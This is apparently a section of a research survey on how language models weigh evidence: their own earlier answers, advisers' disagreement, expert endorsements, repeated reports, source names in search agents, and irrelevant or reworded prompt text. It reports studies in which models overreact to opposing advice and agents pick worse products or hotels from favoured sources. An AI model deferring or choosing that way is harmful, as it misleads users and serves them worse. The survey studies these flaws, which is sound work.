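| Reading | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier score, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Stated percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Chosen phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

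The improvement is less impressive than it seems. One option in four is correct, so giving every option 25% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. Only the phrases had a better Brier score, and only slightly. The fix removes a good deal of overconfidence, but these scores don't show that it helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast ownership bias with sycophancy, but studies of the two measure different things. BASIL and the Pander Score measure whether the model moves toward a position the user has taken. In the ownership study, the user supplies a question with an answer and asks whether the answer is right, without claiming to believe it, so the model has no user opinion to agree with. The wording also differs slightly between versions, since the model rates "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. A model can overrate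 answers that appear in its own turn and still give way when a user objects to them.

### Changing its mind after disagreement

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies in one experiment. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the token probability of each option. Each model then received advice from another language model, along with the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

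The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its accuracy and its answer. Because the prompt stated the accuracy, they could calculate exactly how much the model's confidence should change, which is rarely possible with a user's opinion. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, and confidence should fall to 63%.

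The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. When the first answer was hidden, supporting advice raised the model's confidence by about 1.1 times the correct amount, while opposing advice lowered it by about 2.6 times. In the example above, an overreaction this large would lower confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would change its answer.

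On a two-way question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. But when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the threshold rose to 92% and 96%. Gemma therefore took the adviser's accuracy into account, but reacted far too strongly to disagreement itself.

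Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. Blank advice added no information, but Gemma's confidence was still 21 points too high on average when its first answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer in 85% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 39% when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this attachment to a visible answer:

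- The model might simply copy the answer. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, they replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was still reading the question.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge from training. They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, which put the facts and the earlier answer on an equal footing. The attachment was about as strong as before.
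- The model might favour an answer because it is its own. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the attachment disappeared. The model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

In both the last result and the ownership study, the model gives the same answer more weight when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

GPT-4o showed both the attachment and the overreaction to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview showed the attachment, but its token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers could not compare its confidence with Bayes' rule. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's responses to four-option factual questions also closely predicted its responses to mathematics problems, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to geography.

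Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain these results, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. The advice also came from another model, not the user. They raise, but did not test, the possibility that training a model to please people could still have made it too quick to yield to anyone.

The two errors partly cancel when a model sees both its own answer and an objection. Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average about 9 points too high when it saw both, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. Hiding a model's earlier answer to reduce overconfidence may therefore make the model more likely to accept a bad objection.

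## Experiments on named sources, repetition and majorities

A prompt can attribute a claim to the user, a physician, a newspaper or a government office, and it can repeat the claim several times. A source should change a model's confidence as much as its record on similar questions justifies, and a repeated claim should count as further evidence only if somebody arrived at it independently. To test whether models follow these norms, researchers keep a claim fixed and change the name attached to it or the number of times it appears.

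### Endorsements from students and experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions: algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), law exams (LEXam) and two collections of medical exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA). Each model answered every question once on its own and eight times with an added line saying that someone "thinks the answer is" a particular option. The eight versions covered four ranks of person, each endorsing either a right or a wrong option. For the medical questions, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician.

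The researchers used the probabilities of the option letters to determine each model's answer and entropy. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the outputs of the full R1, answered 54.3% of the MedQA questions correctly without an endorsement.

| Endorser | Accuracy, right endorsement | Accuracy, wrong endorsement | Entropy, wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
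| First-year student | −0.127 | −0.019 | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −0.049 | −0.033 | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +0.116 | −0.093 | +0.109 |
| Physician | +0.381 | −0.356 | −0.261 |

A physician's endorsement raised accuracy to 92% when the endorsed answer was right and lowered it to 19% when it was wrong. In most models, endorsements from higher-ranked sources generally shifted answers more.

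According to the paper's text, the gains from right endorsements start near zero, but its results table shows that a first-year student's right endorsement lowered this model's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. The model chose the right answer less often when the student endorsed it than when the student endorsed a wrong one. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B did the same on MedQA. This would make sense only if first-year students did worse than guessing.

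On the algebra problems, endorsements of wrong answers raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy at every rank of endorser, by 18.5 points for a high-school student and 11.4 for a professor. When the high-school student endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 18.9 points, almost the same as for a wrong one. The added line seems to have helped this model whichever answer it endorsed, perhaps by preparing it to reply with a letter.

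Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. But the experiment took answers straight from the option probabilities, so no model wrote out its reasoning. Without endorsements, the 11 models answered between 18% and 36% of the algebra problems correctly, and guessing among five options gives 20%. The results show how endorsements affect the answer a model gives without written reasoning, but leave open whether working through a problem would protect it.

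The paper interprets the 0.261 fall in entropy as growing confidence in the wrong answer. This is plausible for the distilled DeepSeek model, since a wrong endorsement from a physician changed 61% of its answers. But entropy doesn't show which option became more probable. When a high-school student endorsed a wrong algebra answer, Qwen-2.5-14B's entropy fell by 0.223 while its accuracy rose. Much of the added certainty must therefore have gone to right answers that nobody had endorsed. Reporting the probability of the endorsed letter, as PARROT does, would avoid this problem.

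### When deferring to a physician pays

A model that follows a physician into an error may still be using a good policy. If physicians are right on a share p of such questions, the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy with their endorsements is

0.924 × p + 0.187 × (1 − p)

This exceeds the 54.3% the model reaches alone when p is above 0.48. Board-certified physicians very probably do better than that on medical exams, so this model would gain from real endorsements. In the experiment, endorsers of every rank were right exactly half the time, which made rank worthless as evidence, but the model had no access to that information.

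A model can do well on average and still defer to an adviser on the wrong questions. If the adviser's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the model should switch to the adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 95% sure should keep its answer when a physician who is right 85% of the time disagrees.

Models tend to give up such answers too easily. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's earlier probabilities still count once an outside answer arrives. For the choice between two answers, their formula is

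log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the outside answer

The weight a model gives its initial confidence, measured in log-odds, is w. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to a two-way question, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 79%. With a w of 0.4, it falls to 51%, even if the model judges the source's reliability correctly.

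### Steering a model away from authority

Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the influence of experts by changing the model's internal state. They took correct answers to about 30 questions in each field, written in four styles from novice to expert, with no author mentioned. At each layer, they subtracted the average internal state for the novice-style answers from the average for the expert-style ones. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal representations that here corresponds to expert style.

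When a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a MedMCQA question, subtracting this vector as models answered brought their accuracy back toward its level without endorsements. Adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The vector came from writing style but changed how models responded to job titles, which suggests that models represent the two in related ways. However, the experiment did not compare this vector with a random one, which might also weaken the effect of an added sentence.

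The recovery covers only wrong endorsements. If steering also removes the benefit of correct endorsements, it will make the model less accurate wherever physicians are right more than about half the time.

### Government, newspapers and individuals

Both an endorsement and the model's prior knowledge can affect its answer. To rule out prior knowledge, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested models on invented facts in *Whose Facts Win?*. They built 7,440 pairs of tables describing fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things. The two tables in a pair disagree on one detail, such as a date of birth. Each of 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values.

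The researchers measured the probability of the option letters first without sources and then with a fictional source on each table. For a single pair, the source preference is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives value A 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Averaging over all pairs, with the tables in both orders, removes any effect of table order on the result.

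All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people or social media users). Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title mattered little.

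Models' answers about the credibility of sources did not always match how they used those sources. Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the answer showed the same preference as the model's earlier responses to the tables, but more strongly. In 38, it showed the opposite preference.

The ranking is reasonable for these questions because the agencies suited the subject. For facts about a person, for example, the agency was a civil registry, which should be more reliable on a date of birth than an anonymous account. But the preferences may be too small. If an agency is right 90% of the time and an account 70%, their errors are independent, and one of the two must be right, confidence in the agency's value should be 79%, or 29 points above an even start. Gemma-3-4B's preference for government over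 social media was 3.4 points.

### The same table twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against three forms of social media support. The shift is the change in source preference from the baseline of a single social media account.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
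| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model came to favour the social media version. In the third, the models still preferred the government.

Repeating the table within one account adds no evidence, so the first shift should be zero. The other two prompts contain the same information, that two accounts agree, so their shifts should be equal. They should also be small, because identical tables suggest that one account copied the other. Instead, most of the effect in these models came from printing the table a second time. A second account added about 4 points when the table appeared twice and about 6 when it appeared once.

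Repetition also overturned the preference for tables with a named source. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source partly counteracts it. Repetition may have this effect because, in the text that models learn to predict, a phrase that has already been repeated often appears again.

### Copies, rewordings and outlets

The results with tables might suggest that models ignore who is repeating a claim. A different experiment found that some of them respond to this a great deal. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models short news reports of 80 false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. They varied the number of reports, the wording and the outlets, which were also invented. This table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

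| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

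Llama 3.2 ignored copies from a single outlet but accepted most claims when three outlets carried the same text. Phi-4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. But Llama 3.2 3B was among the models that preferred a repeated table from a single account, so how a model treats repetition depends on the task. A model may favour the more frequent value when choosing between two that conflict, and may give more weight to the source when judging one claim.

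Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim from three copies of a report than from one, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. This is better than counting copies, though anyone can have a language model reword a story. Gemini also made the best use of information about where the reports came from. When a table showed that all three copies came from the same wire story, with no instruction on how to use that information, Gemini accepted 1% of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 88%.

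These figures count yes-or-no verdicts, which can hide or exaggerate changes in confidence. In a second version, the models could also answer "Unsure". Phi-4 then accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Nearly all of the increase came from claims it had been unsure about. Neither version shows how strongly the models should have believed the claims, since the outlets had no track record. But three copies of one story should have about the same effect as a single report, which was not the case for Llama 3.2 and Phi-4.

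Copying is common enough to matter outside the laboratory. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher, because many copies were outside the sample. This supports Goldman's view that we shouldn't assume by default that sources are independent.

### The illusory truth effect

People also tend to believe statements they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977, students rated 60 statements across three sessions two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more valid, whether the statements were true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the average effect was half a standard deviation. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process,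 and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

Schuster and colleagues compare their repetition result with this effect, but the situations differ. A student may have forgotten the source of a statement seen two weeks earlier, while a model's prompt contains both copies and the name of the account that posted them, which is the information needed to discount the second copy.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used a design closer to that of the human experiments. Four models played social media users and scrolled through five feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The ratings other than truth help separate a change in belief from the mere exposure effect, a general liking for familiar things.

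The models behaved in four different ways:

- Gemma-3-4B showed an illusory truth effect, with a boost specific to truth.
- Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated statements higher ratings on every scale, which fits mere exposure.
- Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects.
- GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it was mildly sceptical of repeated posts in its other ratings.

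In the three models where repetition affected truth ratings, it raised them most for implausible statements. An earlier study by Griffin and colleagues found an illusory truth effect in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The newer results show that a finding from one model can't be assumed to hold for language models in general. The models in the newer results were also playing a role when they gave their ratings, and may have rated posts as their characters would.

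### When the prompt states how reports are related

In most of these experiments, the model has to work out whether reports are independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, instead give models every number they need. In each invented case, two sources make three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also gives the starting probability and the correlation between reports from the same source. The model then states a probability, which the researchers compare with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

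At a correlation of 0, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. At a correlation of 1 they are copies, worth one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level:

| Correlation between reports | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
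|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, Haiku treated three copies almost like three independent reports. If the starting probability is 50%, three copies from one source justify 65% confidence, but Haiku's weight of 2.91 gives 86%. GPT-6 Luna often made a different error, just repeating the starting probability.

The strongest models can therefore apply the norm of independence almost perfectly when the prompt states the numbers. Haiku and Luna ran without extended reasoning, so their errors may not come from smaller size alone. Ordinary prompts don't state correlations between sources. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, down from all 998. They could not have computed that answer exactly from a verbal description,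 so the drop mainly shows how much the answer depends on knowing where reports come from.

### Reducing the effect of repetition

The simplest fix is to warn the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This strengthened the preference for government sources and weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

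Retraining worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to imitate the original model, the teacher. The student saw some prompts in which one table appeared twice, but had to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gave when each table appeared once. The quantity to minimise was

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The teacher's input never contains a repeated table. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition. Training used newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies, social media accounts and new fictional facts. At test time, the researchers also added an instruction to consider credibility.

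| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79% in the first comparison and 78% in the second. The method trains the model to ignore a second identical table, which is right if the table is a copy. But a second agency that checked the records itself might publish the same table, and the test does not show whether the trained model would still treat its table as additional evidence.

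A rule that counts each source once has the same weakness. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This reduced Haiku's mean squared distance from the correct probability by 0.030 when the reports were copies, and increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which increased the error of their nearly perfect answers by 0.044 in the independent case. Luna had been giving the reports too little weight, and the instruction reduced its error by 0.014 in the independent case, even though Luna seldom gave the answer the rule implies. So whether the instruction helps depends largely on the errors a model makes without it.

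Developers can also remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues built a filter that groups articles with similar text and shows the model one report from each group. Text similarity alone missed every article that a language model had reworded, so they also checked whether a report named any people, places or organisations that an earlier one did not. They inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles. Without the filter, Phi-4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, Phi-4 accepted 9% when the reports were copies and 14% when they were rewordings, but 34% when the rewordings also contained invented details. The filter also lowered Phi-4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, it worked about as well against false claims but lowered acceptance of true ones by 10 points. The filter cannot detect separate outlets that agree to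 publish the same lie.

### Source preferences in agents

Models increasingly work as agents that search for information and choose what to show a user. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether source names affect those choices. They gave 12 models pairs of items with the same meaning but different sources, such as two versions of a news story, and asked which was better.

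Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, as they should if reliability depends on the topic. Others were harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Models also responded differently to a newspaper's age than to its founding year, although both give the same information.

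Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the models' choices, so the names accounted for much of the preference. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes made the preference stronger.

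In a real search, items from different sources also differ in quality. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. By comparing equally good items in the same position on the page, the researchers identified which sources each of the 12 models preferred or avoided.

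The next comparison covers pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, agents chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. They chose it 2% of the time when the sources were reversed and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral. Swapping the names on otherwise identical product listings changed how often agents chose a listing by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

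A shop's name can be legitimate evidence about whatever a listing leaves out, such as the price. If models preferred a shop only for that reason, adding the price should remove the preference. When Song and colleagues gave both products the same suitable price, the rate at which Tulu-3-8B chose the preferred shop fell from 88% to 59%, but Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96% to 94%. Tulu had used the name mainly as a substitute for the missing price, while Qwen favored it for some other reason.

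Neither study of agents measured confidence. An agent that always picks the more probable of two options will choose one with a probability of 51% every time, so a consistent choice can reflect a tiny difference in confidence. A user who gets the worse hotel is harmed equally whether that difference is small or large.

Song and colleagues also showed how a preference of this kind can arise. They trained three models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. The shop's name had been real evidence during training, and the models kept relying on it even when they had information showing that both products met the same requirements.

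## Experiments on wording, layout and irrelevant text

A physician's endorsement or a shop's name can be evidence, but complimenting the model, rewording an instruction or pasting a Shakespeare play in front of an algebra problem provides almost none. The likelihood ratio of these changes is close to 1, so they should hardly affect a reasoner's confidence.

Text that is irrelevant to the answer can still make a model more or less accurate. If it does, a calibrated model's confidence should change too, so these experiments need to measure both accuracy and confidence.

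### Praise, criticism and unrelated remarks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models' stated confidence with the token probabilities of their answers. On eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or answering MMLU questions, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The two measures were only weakly correlated across questions, with an average correlation of 0.135.

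The researchers then tested the effect of tone by putting a short remark before the prompt. Some remarks called the model's last answer "full of mistakes", some called it perfect, and some were about unrelated things, such as a chat with a toaster. This test covered all eight tasks but only three base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
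|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark significantly raised stated confidence and lowered the correlation. The instruction to report token probabilities had no significant effect on either.

If criticism had any effect, it should have lowered confidence. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to its accuracy on a task being 80% or 50%, so its expected accuracy is 65%. Learning that its last answer was wrong should lower this to 59%, and learning that it was right should raise it to 68%. In the experiment there was no last answer, so neither criticism nor praise gave the model any information about its accuracy.

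Unrelated remarks raised stated confidence by 0.23 points, slightly more than criticism did. This suggests that much of the effect comes from adding any text at all, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt's tone can inflate stated confidence. Praise added a further 0.15 points, and only that part might be due to tone, but the published tests don't compare praise with unrelated remarks directly. The full effect of praise is still small, at about 4 percentage points. The correlation fell more sharply, possibly because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The token probabilities may also have changed.

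Asking a model to rate its confidence can lower the probability it assigns to its answer. In base models, the chosen option's average token probability was 0.62 without the request and 0.57 or 0.60 with it, depending on the template, while accuracy stayed about the same. Post-trained models showed no significant change.

### Long irrelevant text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested much longer additions on five models that reason before they answer. The models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems in four conditions: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an earlier turn with an unrelated problem, and together with a second problem in the same message.

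| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After another turn | With a second problem | Change in reasoning length after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 62.4% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 52.8% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 67.0% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 65.0% | −21% |

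Every model was less accurate in all three altered conditions, though some differences were tiny. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas gave almost the same results in the two models tested, so the strangeness of the plays doesn't explain the effect.

Shorter reasoning didn't always reduce accuracy much. On graduate-level science questions, an unrelated earlier turn cut Gemini's reasoning by 74%, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% when text by Shakespeare came before the questions.

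To measure confidence, Rodionov and colleagues used a sixth model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of 500 mathematics problems. They took reasoning the model had already written, removed the last 64 tokens and placed the rest in different contexts. The model then rated its partial solution with one of ten phrases. These are the shares of solutions that it gave the top rating, "Almost certain":

| Context in which the model wrote the reasoning | Rated alone | Rated after 128 irrelevant tokens | Rated after 16,000 irrelevant tokens | Rated after another turn |
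|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After another turn | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Maximum confidence was more common in every added context than in the plain prompt. The reasoning is the same within each row, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

The first column shows a more sensible response. When it rated its reasoning with no irrelevant text present, the model was less confident in reasoning it had written after Shakespeare. That reasoning tended to be shorter and to contain fewer checks. In normal use, however, the irrelevant text is still there when the model judges its work. The share of top ratings is then 85.4%, compared with 62.0% when the model writes and rates its reasoning without irrelevant text, so the model is more confident in work that it tends to have checked less.

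The change in stated probability was small. Nearly all ratings were one of the top two phrases. If we count these as 85% and 95%, the midpoints of their ranges, the rise from 62.0% to 90.4% in the top row adds less than 3 percentage points to mean confidence. The effect on behaviour was larger. When the model continued the shortened reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The share of continuations containing the word "Wait", which often introduces a check, fell from 11% to 5%.

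Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the ratings with accuracy, so it's unclear which context gives better calibration. But identical reasoning on the same problem cannot justify two different levels of confidence, so at least one of those levels is wrong.

A prompt demanding maximum effort raised accuracy on questions that followed Shakespeare by about 3 points for Qwen3.5 and 4 for Gemma, but lowered it by 2 for gpt-oss-120b. The models' reasoning was still much shorter than with the same prompt and no irrelevant text. The researchers also took Gemma's finished reasoning and added an instruction to check everything again. This raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the Shakespeare stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it, so developers should clear out old material before asking a model to check its work.

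### Rewording the prompt

Small changes to an instruction are a more common kind of irrelevant variation. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested how ten methods of estimating confidence respond to them. They used 11 models and four sets of short factual questions, and scored each method on three properties:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
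- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers that mean the same thing.
- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

A good method should score highly on all three. These are the results for five of the methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over the models:

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
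|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Classifier reading the model's state after the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Classifier reading the model's state before the answer (P(IK)) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence looks the most robust, but mainly because it barely changes at all, even when the answer does. A model that always stated 60% would score a perfect 1 for robustness and stability. P(IK) is the probability that the model will know the answer, estimated from the question alone, so it is the same for every answer to that question.

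The robustness scores also make the methods look better than they are. A score of 0.95 means that confidence typically varies by about 5 percentage points when only the instruction changes. The calculation excludes rewordings that changed the meaning of the answer, which were 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. The average also obscures some extreme cases. When asked about the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of the prompt, but stated a confidence of 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five.

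The sensitivity score also ignores direction, so a method gets credit for changing its confidence even if it gives the wrong answer more confidence. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, random confidence scores had a sensitivity of 0.18, close to the 0.20 for token probability. The evidence for P(True) is stronger, because its sensitivity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, while the sensitivity of stated confidence barely changed.

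Rewording the confidence question changed stated confidence more than rewording the answer instruction did. The standard deviation of stated confidence was 8.7 percentage points across versions of the confidence question and 1.4 across versions of the answer instruction. Some of the variation across confidence questions comes from their different scales. The strongest phrase, "Almost Certain", counted as 95%, so a model that had stated 100% as a number could not express the same confidence in words.

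### Prompt styles and solved examples

Larger changes of format usually affect accuracy as well. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, compared four prompt styles on 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For the five largest models, I average their published results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Prompt style | ECE of token probability | Ranking score |
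|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Question with a request for a probability | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Solved examples | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Solved examples reduced calibration error but also lowered the ranking score, which is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers included (higher is better). The paper reports that examples improved accuracy too, so it's unclear how much they changed confidence.

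The choice and order of examples can also matter. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common among the examples in its prompt or appeared near the end. To correct for this, they replaced the real input with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and measured the probability the model gave each label. They then divided the label probabilities for real inputs by these values and rescaled the results. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% for "N/A" and 66% for a film review, the corrected probability for the review is 56%.

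Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in newer models. When the examples in a prompt included very high confidence scores, the models mostly gave scores of 8 to 10. Two examples with identical scores also made the models' own scores less varied, which weakened their correlation with token probability. These results confirm that models imitate the answers in their examples, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the order of the examples or the balance of labels.

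Favouring a common label can be reasonable, because the balance of labels can be evidence about the next one. If three of four randomly chosen reviews are positive, a reasoner who began with no idea of the overall proportion should expect the next to be positive with 67% probability. The order of the reviews usually shouldn't affect this estimate, but it can matter if positive and negative reviews tend to come in runs.

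### "I'm certain it's"

Words that express certainty can affect a model's accuracy even when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) added 50 different phrases to trivia questions. For example, the model had to complete "What is the capital of France? I think it's" or "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's".

Across four datasets, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On TriviaQA, it scored 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with a phrase about needing to double-check. Most of the drop in accuracy came from verbs that presuppose the answer is true, as in "We realize it's". Phrases that mentioned a source generally helped. GPT-3 scored 66% with "Online says it's", compared with 63% for the plain question.

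Phrases expressing certainty made GPT-3 a good deal less accurate than phrases expressing doubt, but slightly more confident. On TriviaQA, it gave its correct answers an average probability of 55% after phrases expressing certainty and 53% after phrases expressing doubt. Entropy was also lower after the phrases expressing certainty.

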